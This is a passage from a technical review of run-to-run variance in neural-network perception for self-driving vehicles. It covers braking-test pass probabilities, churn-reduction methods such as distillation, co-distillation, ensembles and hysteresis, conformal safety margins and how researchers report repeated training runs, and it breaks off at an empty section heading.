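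The researchers ran five detectors on simulated drives towards a sign and checked the findings against recordings from a real test vehicle. For each image, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the five confidence scores, counting any score below 0.20 as zero. They called a situation safe if the mean was above a chosen limit while the car was still further away than its stopping distance. Fog and low sun affected the detectors most. Objects that partly hid the sign increased the disagreement between the detectors, and adding bad weather reduced performance further. The effects were larger at greater distances.

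The standard deviation in this study measures the spread across five detectors of different designs (YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR), not run-to-run variance. All five were trained on the same photographs, but no design was trained repeatedly, so the study can't show how much the seed matters. It doesn't measure execution variance either, because a car equipped only with YOLOv8 uses the same detector on every drive.

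The measured disagreement also depends on how it is calculated. Suppose four detectors give scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and the fifth gives 0.19. Counting the last score as zero raises the standard deviation (with a divisor of 5) from 0.25 to 0.32. Different designs may also use the confidence scale differently, so two detectors can give different scores even when both have found the sign. Disagreement is more useful as a warning that an image is difficult than as an estimate of how often one car would miss the sign. Agreement is weaker evidence that an image is easy, since all five detectors could miss a faded sign if their shared training photographs included none like it.

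### Repeated braking tests

A repeated braking test on a track involves the whole vehicle, so the tyres, the brakes and small differences in speed can affect the outcome as well as the sensors, the timing and the network. The test measures how much the outcome varies but does not isolate the cause.

In 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, issued FMVSS No. 127, a standard for automatic emergency braking, with a compliance date of September 2029 for most new cars and light trucks. As issued, it requires them to avoid touching a vehicle ahead in tests at up to 62 mph (100 km/h), and to avoid a pedestrian dummy in daylight and in darkness. Its text contains no allowance for failed runs, so repeatability affects whether a vehicle complies with the law. An earlier version of NHTSA's consumer rating programme accepted five successes in seven runs.

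The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group of car manufacturers, argued that avoiding all contact at such speeds was not practicable with available technology. NHTSA disagreed and kept the requirement in November 2024. The trade group challenged the standard in court in January 2025.

Which cars pass depends heavily on the number of runs and the number of permitted failures. If the runs are independent and a car has the same probability of avoiding the target in each, it passes with the following probabilities.

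| Chance of success in each run | One run, no failure allowed | Seven runs, no failure allowed | Five successes in seven runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 93% | Almost 100% |
| 95% | 95% | 70% | 99.6% |
| 80% | 80% | 21% | 85% |
| 50% | 50% | 1% | 23% |

The five-in-seven rule protects a manufacturer whose good car has one unlucky run. It also gives a car that hits the target in one run out of five an 85% chance of passing. Allowing no failures catches more unreliable cars, but only if the tester repeats the run, because a car that succeeds 80% of the time still has an 80% chance of passing a single run. A rule that allows no failures also becomes stricter with each added scenario. A car with a 99% chance of success in each of 30 tests has only a 74% chance of passing them all, which helps explain why manufacturers might want a larger safety margin than the standard appears to require.

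After seven runs without a failure, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of failure still extends to 41%. Bringing the upper limit below 1% would take 368 such runs, as calculated earlier for repeated trials of one network. Few test tracks could do that many runs for every scenario.

Testers can learn more from each run if they measure the gap between the stopped car and the target instead of recording only a pass or fail. If the gap is normally distributed with a mean of 30 centimetres and a standard deviation of 30 centimetres, the car would touch the target in 16% of runs but still have a 30% chance of passing seven in a row. The gaps measured in those seven runs would show that the car had often stopped only just in time.

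## Experiments on reducing variance

Engineers can try to reduce run-to-run variance when they train a network, when they replace it with a new version, or in the software that uses its output. Most experiments on this have used image classifiers, and few have measured the effect on a pedestrian's bounding box at a braking threshold. Two networks may agree more often because both are right more often or because they now make the same mistakes, so lower churn is not always an improvement.

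### Fixed seeds and deterministic software

The most direct way to get the same network twice is to remove everything random from training. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues tried this in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, training a 32-layer network five times on CIFAR-10 for each setting. With nothing fixed, two runs on a CPU disagreed on 8.0% of the test images. Giving every run the same initial weights lowered disagreement to 5.7%, while fixing only the data order and augmentation left it at 7.9%. Fixing everything eliminated disagreement on the CPU, but runs on a GPU still disagreed on 3.7% of the images, and their weights drifted apart within 100 training steps. Deterministic software can remove this remaining disagreement, but it increased training time by 1% to 85% for most standard networks in Zhuang and colleagues' tests.

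It is easy to read too much into a churn of zero. Training can be written as a function,

$$w = T(\text{data}, \text{settings}, \text{seed})$$

where $w$ is the finished set of weights. With deterministic software, the same inputs always give the same weights, so retraining with seed 7 reproduces the same missed pedestrians every time. As Jordan's experiments suggest, though, adding new recordings can change the network about as much as a new seed would. The sensitivity belongs to $T$, and fixing the seed only hides it. To reduce it, engineers have to change how the network learns.

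### Starting from the same pretrained network

Many teams start training from weights already learned on another task, so every run begins from the same reasonable solution. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks are much less sensitive to a single small change. Full retraining is a harder test because the randomness continues throughout training.

In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned two networks from the same ImageNet weights on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. The first network was right and the second wrong on 7.8% of the test images, an outcome they call a negative flip. Two networks trained from scratch on ImageNet had a negative flip rate of 6.4%. These rates are 32% and 30%, respectively, of what they would be if each pair's errors were unrelated, so pretraining brought no visible benefit, though the two results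 come from different datasets.

Starting a new network from the old one's weights makes the two disagree a little less. In *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021) trained small networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and then trained new ones on 2,000. The new networks disagreed with the old ones on 52.0% of the test images when they started from random weights and on 47.6% when they started from the old weights. In driving, pretraining made Codevilla and colleagues' networks vary less between runs in empty streets but hardly at all in dense traffic. Reusing weights takes almost no extra effort if a suitable network already exists, so there is little reason not to do it, but it doesn't make updates predictable.

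### Averaging weights

Weight averaging tries to cancel the random part of training without making the vehicle run extra networks. In stochastic weight averaging, the program saves the weights $w_1, \dots, w_m$ at intervals late in training and uses their mean:

$$\bar{w} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j$$

Prastalo and Jablonka tested this on their nine chemistry datasets, saving the weights after every epoch in the second half of training. They also tested deep ensembles and a version of dropout that averages 20 predictions from one network, with random parts switched off each time. The three methods changed churn by between −22% and +13% relative to ordinary training, with no consistent direction. Each run used a different sample of the training data, and all the weights saved during one run reflect the same sample.

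Averaging the weights of separate runs looks more promising. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) does this with several new networks and reports that it reduces negative flips as effectively as averaging the networks' outputs. The developer must train several networks, but the deployed system runs only one. The method requires the network with averaged weights to perform well, which is what Kwok and colleagues' loss barrier measures. Networks that start from the same pretrained weights are more likely to meet this condition than networks trained from scratch, for which changing a single weight at the start was enough to create a barrier. Neither paper tested weight averaging on a driving detector.

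### Training two networks to agree

Bhojanapalli and colleagues also changed the training itself. In their version of co-distillation, two networks with different initial weights train side by side, with a penalty for predicting different probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L} = L(w_1) + L(w_2) + \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D\bigl(p_1(x_i), p_2(x_i)\bigr), \qquad D(p, q) = \sum_{c}(p_c - q_c)\ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

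Here $L$ is the ordinary loss, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $D$ compares the two networks' probabilities for each class $c$. If one network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.4, with the rest on "background", $D$ is 0.38. If they give 0.6 and 0.5, $D$ is 0.04. After training, the developer keeps only one network. Training takes twice as much computation, but running the network takes no more than before.

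A network's lead is the gap in probability between its first and second choices for an image. Two networks can choose different classes only if the total difference between their probabilities exceeds the smaller of their leads, so the penalty reduces that difference. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also tried to widen the leads by rewarding confident predictions. This requires no extra computation during training, but on ImageNet it lowered churn only from 15.2% to 14.9% and increased the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 3.7 to 6.2 points.

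Co-distillation had a much larger effect. The table gives the churn between single networks from separate runs, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | Churn, ordinary training | Churn, co-distillation | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, co-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.7% | 4.3% | 94.0% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.8% | 17.7% | 73.3% | 76.6% |
| ImageNet | 15.2% | 11.5% | 76.0% | 76.7% |
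| iNaturalist | 27.0% | 21.7% | 61.0% | 61.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 14.3% | 8.5% | 87.2% | 89.6% |

The ImageNet results support the main objection to suppressing disagreement, which is that it can preserve errors and remove a useful warning. When one ordinary network misclassified an image, a second gave a different answer 44.8% of the time, compared with 32.4% for co-distilled networks. The share of all images on which both networks gave the same wrong answer, calculated from these rates and the error rates, rose from 13.3% to 15.7%, even though each network made fewer errors. A developer who looks for mistakes by comparing two networks would therefore catch about a third of the first network's errors instead of nearly half. Disagreement also became a slightly less reliable warning, since the first network was wrong in 66% of disagreements, down from 71%.

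For a vehicle that runs a single network, co-distillation still looks worthwhile because accuracy improved. But a developer who wants to use disagreement as a warning should measure it between networks trained without the penalty. Prastalo and Jablonka found that one extra retraining is enough to identify many unstable decisions. When they ranked molecules by how much the two networks' predictions differed, the top 30% contained 58% to 100% of the class changes. This check finds decisions that are likely to change but misses errors that all the networks share.

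Prastalo and Jablonka also applied a similar penalty to two networks trained on different resamples of the data and averaged their outputs. On one dataset, churn fell from 16.1% to 5.7% with the strongest penalty that lowered accuracy there by no more than 2 points. Neither team tested the penalty on detectors, which would require a rule for matching the two networks' boxes before comparing their probabilities.

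### Preventing failed training runs

Sometimes a few failed runs cause most of the spread. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, used camera images to train simulated robots to walk, hop or reach. They ran a leading reinforcement learning method with 40 seeds on each of five tasks. Most runs on the walking task went well, but several never learned to walk.

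Unlucky initial weights and early experience did not explain the failures, since runs that shared both were hardly more alike than other runs. Poor image features did not explain them either. Starting with a pretrained image network lowered the reward's standard deviation, averaged over the tasks, only from 181.0 to 174.2, and it also lowered the average reward.

The problem was in the last step of the network, which passes the output $x$ through $\tanh(x)$ to keep each action between −1 and 1. The learning signal passes back through the same function, which multiplies it by the slope, $1 - \tanh^2(x)$. For an action of 0.5 the slope is 0.75, but for an action of 0.999 it is only 0.002. In the failed runs, the outputs had become so large that the actions stayed near their limits and the network almost stopped learning.

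The most effective single fix was to divide the vector of features $h$ that enters the last layer by its own length:

$$\hat{h} = \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Bjorck and colleagues combined this with a small penalty on large outputs and extra training of the image network at the start. Over 40 seeds, the average standard deviation fell from 181.0 to 81.8, and the average reward rose from 405 to 594. On the walking task, the standard deviation fell from 350 to 6. The changes take only a few lines of code. A version with further changes had less than a third of the original standard deviation across 21 tasks.

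This remedy avoids the objection to co-distillation because it removes bad networks instead of making their errors more alike. Some alternatives were less helpful, such as spectral normalisation, which reduced the standard deviation to 105.2 but cut the average reward by 31%. All the tests used one learning method in simulation, and the diagnosis depends on how that method limits its actions. The driving networks that hardly moved in Tetteh and Fleming's experiment may have failed for a different reason.

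### Keeping an update close to the old network

When engineers update a network, they can use the old one as a second teacher. In distillation, the new network learns from a mixture of the true label and the old network's probabilities $g(x)$:

$$\text{target} = \lambda \cdot \text{label} + (1-\lambda)\, g(x)$$

Jiang and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to minimising the loss under a limit on churn. In outline, let $R$ be the ordinary loss, $C$ the distance between the old and new probabilities (a smooth substitute for churn), and $\mu$ the price of that distance. For an image with true class probabilities $p$, old predictions $g$ and new predictions $h$, the usual logarithmic loss gives

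$$R + \mu C = -\sum_{c}(p_c + \mu g_c)\ln h_c + \text{constant}$$

Dividing by $1 + \mu$ turns this into the loss for the mixed target, with $\lambda = 1/(1+\mu)$. A stricter limit on churn means a larger $\mu$, which puts more weight on the old network.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, distillation lowered churn from 52.0% to 29.1% with no loss of accuracy compared with ordinary retraining. The results are averages of 100 runs. The networks were weak because they had few training images, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a mature detector. Distillation adds little computation, since the old network only has to process the training data.

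Distillation can also teach the new network the old one's mistakes. Suppose the old network gave a real pedestrian a probability of 0.2. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the target is 0.6, which is still above 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.3$, it falls to 0.44, so training pushes the new network to repeat the miss.

The anchor loss, an older method, uses the true label wherever the old network was wrong. Its churn on CIFAR-10 was 45.8%, compared with 29.1% for distillation. Jiang and colleagues argue that the anchor loss discards useful information that the old network's probabilities contain about doubtful labels. But churn also counts corrected errors, so a method that corrects more of them will look worse by this measure. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) describes distillation as a trade-off between matching the old network and learning from new data, and says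 that lowering churn further limits the new network's performance.

### Penalising newly introduced errors

Yan and colleagues wanted to prevent new errors without discouraging corrections. Their positive-congruent training adds a penalty that is larger for images the old network classified correctly:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[-\ln p_{\text{new}}(y_i \mid x_i) + \lambda\bigl(\alpha + \beta\, c_i\bigr)\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z_{\text{new}}(x_i) - z_{\text{old}}(x_i)\rVert^2\Bigr]$$

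The first term is the ordinary loss for the true label $y_i$. In the second, $z$ is a network's class scores before it converts them to probabilities, and $c_i$ is 1 if the old network was right and 0 if it was wrong. With $\lambda = 1$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 5$, the second term penalizes a departure from the old scores six times as heavily on an image the old network got right as on one it got wrong.

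This was tested by training the same 18-layer design twice on ImageNet. The old network had an error rate of 30.24%. The table's last two columns are calculated from the published error and flip rates.

| How the second network trained | Error rate | New errors | Old errors corrected | Old errors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.29% | 6.44% | 6.39% | 23.85% |
| Equal penalty on all images ($\beta = 0$) | 31.12% | 3.90% | 3.02% | 27.22% |
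| Positive-congruent training | 30.47% | 2.35% | 2.12% | 28.12% |

New errors fell by almost two thirds, but so did corrections. The second network kept 93% of the old errors, compared with 79% after ordinary training. The larger weight did not prevent this because the method still pulls the network towards the old scores on every image. With no penalty on the images that the old network got wrong ($\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 1$), new errors fell only to 5.25%. Yan and colleagues explain that the new network has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the images in order to reproduce its correct answers.

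The same trade-off appeared when a larger 50-layer network replaced the old one. A variant of the method reduced new errors from 4.9% to 2.9% of images but also reduced corrections from 9.3% to 6.8%. Neither figure measures how serious the errors are. The developer of a driving detector would need to know whether the lost corrections included pedestrians close to the car.

Updates that add classes are harder, such as adding "scooter rider" to a detector that already recognises cyclists and pedestrians. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) adds a constant to the scores of the new classes during training and removes it afterwards. Because the constant favours the new classes, the network has to learn to recognise the old ones by a wider margin. Used alone, this would leave the new classes underlearned, so the network also distils correct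 answers from the old network and from a separate new one trained in the ordinary way. On ImageNet, negative flips fell from 9.2% to 6.1%, compared with 7.2% for the best competing method tested, while the overall error rate hardly changed, from 32.9% to 32.8%. The main drawback is having to train the extra network.

Developers can also keep the old network after the update. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes methods that choose between the old and new predictions, or combine them, for each input. If a vehicle accepted detections from either network, it would keep every old detection above the threshold, but it would also keep the old false alarms and have to run both networks. All the update experiments above concern classification, so it is uncertain how well their results apply to bounding boxes, distances and speeds.

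### Deep ensembles and the limit set by shared errors

A deep ensemble runs several separately trained networks and combines their outputs. Let $X_1, \dots, X_k$ be the errors of $k$ networks, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and let any two have correlation $r$. The sum contains $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances, which leads to the formula that Bouthillier and colleagues gave for the average of correlated runs:

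$$\text{Var}(\bar{X}) = \frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)r\sigma^2}{k^2} = \sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right)$$

Adding networks reduces only the second term. Suppose the error in each network's estimate of the distance to a pedestrian has a standard deviation of 1 metre. The table shows the standard deviation of the error after averaging the networks' estimates.

| Correlation of errors | 2 networks | 5 networks | 10 networks | Unlimited |
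|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 m | 0.45 m | 0.32 m | 0 m |
| 0.3 | 0.81 m | 0.66 m | 0.61 m | 0.55 m |
| 0.7 | 0.92 m | 0.87 m | 0.85 m | 0.84 m |
| 0.9 | 0.97 m | 0.96 m | 0.95 m | 0.95 m |

Yan and colleagues' results indicate how large the correlation can be. Their two ordinary ImageNet networks were both wrong on 23.85% of the images. If their errors were independent, the figure would be about 9.2%. Dividing the 14.7-point excess by the variance of a single network's error, about 0.211, gives a correlation of 0.70. At that correlation, going from five networks to an unlimited number would improve the distance estimate by only 3 centimetres.

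An ensemble can still be much more stable than a single network. One can think of each network's error as a part that all networks share, with variance $r\sigma^2$, plus an individual part with variance $(1-r)\sigma^2$. Averaging shrinks the individual part and leaves the shared part alone. If the developer then retrains the whole ensemble on the same data, only the individual part changes, so the difference between the old and new ensembles has variance

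$$\frac{2(1-r)\sigma^2}{k}$$

which has no lower limit. Ensembles of 16 networks showed the same pattern. Compared with single networks, the error rate fell from 30.2% to 26.1%, while the negative flip rate between two such ensembles fell from 6.4% to 1.7%. The fall in flips is close to the factor of four that the formula suggests, since the typical difference shrinks by $\sqrt{16}$. A large ensemble can therefore become almost perfectly consistent while keeping most of its errors.

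The shared part also includes the effects of the training data. This may be why Prastalo and Jablonka's deep ensembles, whose networks were all trained on one sample, didn't reliably lower churn when the sample changed. Bagging, which trains each network on its own random resample, lowered churn by 40% to 54% on all nine datasets. It may suit developers who regularly add recordings, though their datasets are usually much larger than these nine, which had 304 to 4,658 training examples.

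*Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) describes a detector trained with five seeds on Cityscapes, a dataset of urban driving images. The single networks averaged 51.46 mAP with a standard deviation of 0.82, and an ensemble of all five scored 54.29. That gain is more than three times the standard deviation, so it is probably larger than the gain from picking the best of the five networks. The experiment included only one ensemble, so it can't show how much ensembles vary.

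Running five networks takes about five times as much computing per frame as running one. If the vehicle can't run them in parallel, the extra delay lengthens its stopping distance. A developer can instead train one network to imitate the ensemble. But in Bhojanapalli and colleagues' ImageNet test, a network trained to imitate an ensemble of two had a churn of 12.9%, compared with 11.5% for co-distillation, which also took less computing to train.

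An ensemble also provides a warning when its networks disagree. Vassilev and colleagues simulated an approach to a stop sign partly hidden by a parked ambulance. Their five detectors disagreed widely between about 25 and 10 metres from the sign. But average confidence was close to zero at 25.55 metres, the stopping distance they used, so the warning came too late for a comfortable stop. With an altered sign in clear weather, average confidence fell to about 0.15 at 31.55 metres and the disagreement shrank. A monitor that checked only for disagreement would not have given a warning, because all five detectors had low confidence that it was a stop sign.

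### Tracking over frames and using two thresholds

A vehicle can also steady its decisions by combining frames. *Unsupervised Hard Example Mining from Videos for Improved Object Detection* (2018) reports that detections that appear in only one video frame are often false. A tracker can therefore accept an object only if the detector finds it in, say, at least three of the last five frames. If the detector finds a real pedestrian in 80% of frames and the frames are independent, the tracker accepts the pedestrian 94% of the time. It accepts a false object that appears in 5% of frames only 0.1% of the time.

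Consecutive real frames are correlated, so the correlation formula applies to them too. A network that doesn't recognise a wheelchair in one frame will probably miss it in the next four as well. At ten frames per second, waiting for a third frame also takes at least 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 48 km/h travels 2.7 metres.

Hysteresis uses one threshold for accepting an object and a lower one for dropping it. With confidence $c_t$ in frame $t$, the rule is

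$$s_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c_t \ge T_{\text{high}} \\ 0 & \text{if } c_t < T_{\text{low}} \\ s_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $s_t = 1$ means that the software treats the object as present. Take the scores 0.52, 0.38, 0.42, 0.37 and 0.44. With a single threshold of 0.4, the object disappears twice and returns twice. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.3, it stays present throughout. The calculation adds almost no computing time, but a false alarm also lasts longer, and a higher upper threshold delays the first detection. A developer can avoid that delay by keeping the upper threshold at 0.4 and lowering only the other one.

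Hysteresis steadies decisions within a drive but can make two drives differ more. Suppose a car accepts an object when its score rises above 0.5 and drops it when the score falls below 0.3. If the score peaks at 0.51 on one approach and 0.49 on the next, and otherwise stays between 0.3 and 0.5, the car accepts and keeps the object on the first approach but never accepts it on the second. With a single threshold of 0.4, the decisions on the two approaches would have been much more alike. Repeated tests should therefore start well before the object comes into view, so that they include the moment of acceptance.

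Hysteresis could have stabilised the decision in one of Vassilev and colleagues' simulations, although they did not test it. At night in the rain, the average confidence in the partly hidden stop sign rose to 0.68 at 16.55 metres, fell to 0.55 at 13.55 metres and reached 0.75 at about 12.55 metres. With a threshold of 0.65 for accepting the sign and 0.5 for dropping it, the car would have continued to accept the sign when confidence fell. It would still have first accepted the sign about 9 metres too late to stop comfortably.

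### A statistical guarantee for one fixed model

Developers can also leave the network unchanged and allow for its errors. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) did this for a four-legged robot that walks through rooms full of chairs. It enlarged every box from the robot's obstacle detector by a fixed margin. The margin was chosen using conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to provide a probability guarantee.

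They start with $N$ example rooms in which they know where the obstacles are. For each room $i$, they find the smallest margin $U_i$ that makes the enlarged boxes cover every obstacle from every sampled robot position. They sort these margins and, for a permitted failure rate $\varepsilon$, use the one with rank

$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$$

counting from the smallest. With 400 rooms and a permitted failure rate of 15%, this is the 341st. The proof relies on symmetry. If the new room comes from the same distribution as the examples, its own required margin is equally likely to have any rank among the 401. The chance that it is no larger than the chosen margin is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85%. This guarantee averages over possible sets of example rooms. Dixit and colleagues use a stricter rank so that the 85% holds with 99% confidence for the set they actually have.

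Requiring a margin that works from every position matters because the robot's route depends on what it detects. Larger boxes send the robot along different routes, where it sees the chairs from new angles, so a margin based on average performance along the old routes would no longer be valid.

The required margin was 0.73 metres, which would block many gaps between chairs. To recover some of the space, the robot combines its detections as it moves and treats a spot as occupied only if the enlarged boxes have covered it in every view so far. This is safe if the margin is large enough for the room, because the boxes then cover the real obstacles in every view.

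In a real room with 30 arrangements of chairs, the robot avoided collisions in 90% of trials, against a target of 85%. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 98%, so the result is consistent with the 85% guarantee but doesn't confirm it. With a smaller margin of 0.02 metres, based on average performance, the robot collided in half the trials. In simulation, the larger margin prevented all collisions in 100 rooms, but the robot reached its goal slightly less often.

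The guarantee applies to one network, so it does not reduce retraining variance. A retrained network needs a new calibration, which may produce a different margin. The original and retrained networks could both meet the 85% target but fail in different rooms. The method also assumes that obstacles stand still and that the example rooms are representative, which would be difficult to ensure on public roads. Lower failure rates require far more example rooms. The basic rule requires at least 99 for a failure rate of 1%, and almost a million for a rate of one in a million.

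## What researchers report and what safety standards require

A new training method can look better or more stable than the old one because its developers happened to use a good random seed. Readers can rule this out only if the developers report several runs, and many report just one. Every published result on the truck benchmark discussed earlier comes from a single training run, and none of the 11 papers on certified robustness that Le and Cao surveyed gave a confidence interval. Those are small samples from narrow fields, but there is a larger count for computer security research.

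### How often researchers repeat training

In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply reinforcement learning with neural networks to computer security, for example to defend a company's network or find flaws in websites. They started with 1,603 papers, kept those from a leading venue or with an average of more than ten citations a year, and then narrowed these down by topic. Two reviewers assessed each paper separately. They chose the milder verdict when the evidence was ambiguous.

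| What the reviewers looked for | Missing | Partial | Present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several training runs, with an analysis of variance | 38 | 6 | 22 |
| Training settings and network design | 21 | 24 | 21 |
| Evidence that training had levelled off | 28 | 19 | 19 |

Only a third of the papers properly analysed how much results varied between training runs. The review covered influential papers and resolved doubts in their favour, so other papers in that field probably do no better.

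The figures don't apply directly to perception research. Results in reinforcement learning tend to vary more between runs than results from training on labelled examples, so its researchers have more reason to repeat their experiments. Perception researchers may repeat experiments less often because they expect steadier results, but the review does not cover them.

Reporting an interval for each method doesn't guarantee a sound conclusion either. In one experiment, McFadden and colleagues trained a program to search websites for security flaws, using two ways of describing a website's state to it and 20 training runs for each. The program found 75.2% of the flaws with the original description (95% interval 59.4 to 90.9) and 85.3% with a revised one (76.7 to 94.0). They call this a significant improvement, but the two intervals imply that the 10.1-point difference has a standard error of about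 8.6 points, so its own 95% interval runs from roughly −7 to 28 points. With that much variation, a conclusive comparison would take about 113 unpaired runs of each version, though an analysis of paired runs might have needed fewer.

### A driving planner trained once

In *Auto-JEPA*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) are unusually open about what their results depend on. Their driving planner takes four images from a front camera, the car's recent positions and a route command, and predicts what kind of path the car should follow for the next four seconds. It retrieves the 300 most similar paths from 110,335 recorded ones. One network then ranks these paths, and another rejects those likely to leave the drivable area. The planner scored 91.3 out of 100 on NAVSIM, a benchmark that evaluates planned paths against 12,146 recorded scenes.

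Yang and colleagues state in their supplement that all the benchmark figures come from one evaluation of one selected model and are "not averages over independently retrained models". They explain that the full evaluation takes a lot of computation and that the evaluation software has no built-in way to combine results from several seeds.

The disclosure is useful, but the explanation is weak. The researchers scored at least five versions of the planner on the full test set, most of them with a part removed or fewer paths retrieved. With the same amount of evaluation, they could have tested five retrained planners and averaged the scores by hand. Retraining would have required more compute, but the image network stays frozen, and they trained the other parts on one or two GPUs.

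Whether the missing runs matter depends on how much the planner varies. If two planners each have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between training runs, a comparison of single runs is convincing at the usual 5% level only if the gap exceeds

$$1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma \approx 2.8\,\sigma$$

Yang and colleagues' planner leads the next best one in the paper's comparison table by 1.0 point, so the lead is convincing if $\sigma$ is below about 0.36. CLOVER, the planner discussed earlier that scored about 94.5 on the same benchmark but is missing from that table, had a standard deviation of only 0.007 over three seeds. Three runs give a poor estimate, but even six times that value is far below 0.36. If the planners in the table vary as little as CLOVER, the lead is real. Yang and colleagues used CLOVER's ranking network as the starting point for their own, which makes similar variation more plausible.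 But their planner depends on four separately trained parts, and errors in one can affect the next. Retraining the planner three times would have given a first estimate of $\sigma$.

Removing the check for drivable areas lowered the score by 0.3 points. Apart from the check, both versions use the same trained networks, so the drop can't come from the usual seed differences between training runs. The result shows that the check helped this planner on these scenes, but another planner trained by the same method might gain more or less from it.

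The choice of evaluation software had a much larger effect. On a later version of the benchmark, the same planner scored 85.6 with the original software and 89.1 with the updated official software. Yang and colleagues took the other planners' scores from published sources, so a difference of a point or two in their table could come from the software alone.

One of their experiments also shows how a large number of scenes can obscure how few runs were tested. They covered all the road users in the images and measured how much the planner's prediction changed, then covered random areas of the same total size. Covering the road users had the larger effect in 71.1% of 15,364 samples. This is good evidence about one planner, but they conclude that their training method encourages a model to focus on what matters for planning, and the experiment tested only one model trained with that method.

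### When cost is a good reason

McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five training runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims, though they acknowledge that there is no agreed number. The table shows what this would mean for Lyu and colleagues' truck detector, which has a standard deviation of 0.67 NDS and takes 7.5 GPU-days per run.

| Runs per method | Half-width of the 95% interval for one method's average | GPU-days for two methods |
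|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 NDS | 75 |
| 20 | 0.31 NDS | 300 |
| 50 | 0.19 NDS | 750 |

Five runs of each method would occupy a machine with eight GPUs for more than nine days, and 50 runs for about three months. A strict rule would shut many university groups out of the field and take computing time away from new ideas.

The harm from false conclusions is harder to see because much of it falls on other people. Suppose researchers propose 100 changes to a detector, of which 20 are real improvements. In simulations by Bouthillier and colleagues, comparing single runs detected about 25% of real improvements and gave a false alarm about 10% of the time. At those rates, the researchers would announce 5 real improvements and 8 false ones, and other teams would then build on all 13. The repeated-run test that Bouthillier and colleagues propose detected about 70% of real improvements and gave a false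 alarm about 5% of the time, so it would yield 14 real improvements and 4 false ones.

These numbers depend on how many of the changes are real improvements. If 50 of the 100 were, even single runs would produce 12 or 13 real discoveries and only 5 false ones. The first case seems more realistic for a mature field such as object detection, where most easy improvements are probably gone.

A laboratory can save money by trying every idea once and repeating only the promising ones. In the first example, it would repeat the experiment for 13 ideas instead of 100 and end up with 3 or 4 real improvements and probably no false ones. However, it would already have discarded 15 of the 20 good ideas after the single runs. A more lenient first round would keep more of them but cost more.

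When repeated training runs are too expensive, researchers have a good reason to make a smaller claim. One run is enough to report that a particular network scored 91.3, and a company that plans to release that network may not need more runs for this purpose. But a single run doesn't show that the training method is better than another, or that a network retrained next month will be as good.

### What to report

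Suppose a team compares an old and a new training method for a pedestrian detector, using five seeds for each, and counts how many of 1,000 test pedestrians each network misses.

| Seed | Missed, old method | Missed, new method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 9 | −3 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | −1 |
| 3 | 14 | 12 | −2 |
| 4 | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| 5 | 11 | 7 | −4 |
| Mean | 11.2 | 9.0 | −2.2 |

The 95% interval for the paired difference is −3.8 to −0.6, so the new method appears to miss fewer pedestrians. Publishing the individual scores takes no extra work and lets readers check this calculation or apply a different test. It also shows the worst run, which matters because five runs are too few to estimate most measures of the tail.

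The team should also report what it varied. If the seed set the initial weights, data order and augmentation while the recordings stayed the same, the interval does not include the variation that new recordings would add. The team should name the GPU type, the software versions (including the evaluation software) and the confidence threshold. It should also fix the number of runs in advance and list every run it started, including failed and discarded runs. Lyu and colleagues, for example, discarded a run whose low score turned out to be within the normal range.

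The report should then explain how the team chose the network for release. In the example, the network from seed 5 missed only 7 pedestrians. If the team picked it because of that result, it would probably miss closer to the average of 9 on new recordings. The team should choose the network using separate validation recordings and publish both its test result and the average over all seeds.

Yang and colleagues document most of their selection choices well. They give the rule for choosing the saved version of each of the four trained parts, and they state that they did not use the test scenes to choose training lengths, learning rates or thresholds. They do not say this about the number of retrieved paths. They report test scores for three values they tried during development, and the final planner uses the one that scored highest. The gain over the next value was only 0.2 points, so any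 bias from this choice is small.

A safety review needs more than averages, because a new method may be better on average but worse in a case that matters a great deal. Suppose the engineers had listed certain hazardous cases before the experiment, including a wheelchair user crossing at night. All five old networks detect this person, but four of the five new ones do not. The difference could still be due to chance (p ≈ 0.05), but it is a good reason to look at the recordings and train more networks.

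The report should therefore state how many networks miss each hazardous case at the threshold the vehicle will use, and list the objects that every network misses. This adds no training cost because the networks already exist. The yes/no decisions of ten networks on all of the roughly 122,000 objects in the nuScenes validation set would fit in a file of about 150 kilobytes. Anyone with that file could calculate churn, flip rates and shared errors.

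### Two kinds of stability in aviation guidance

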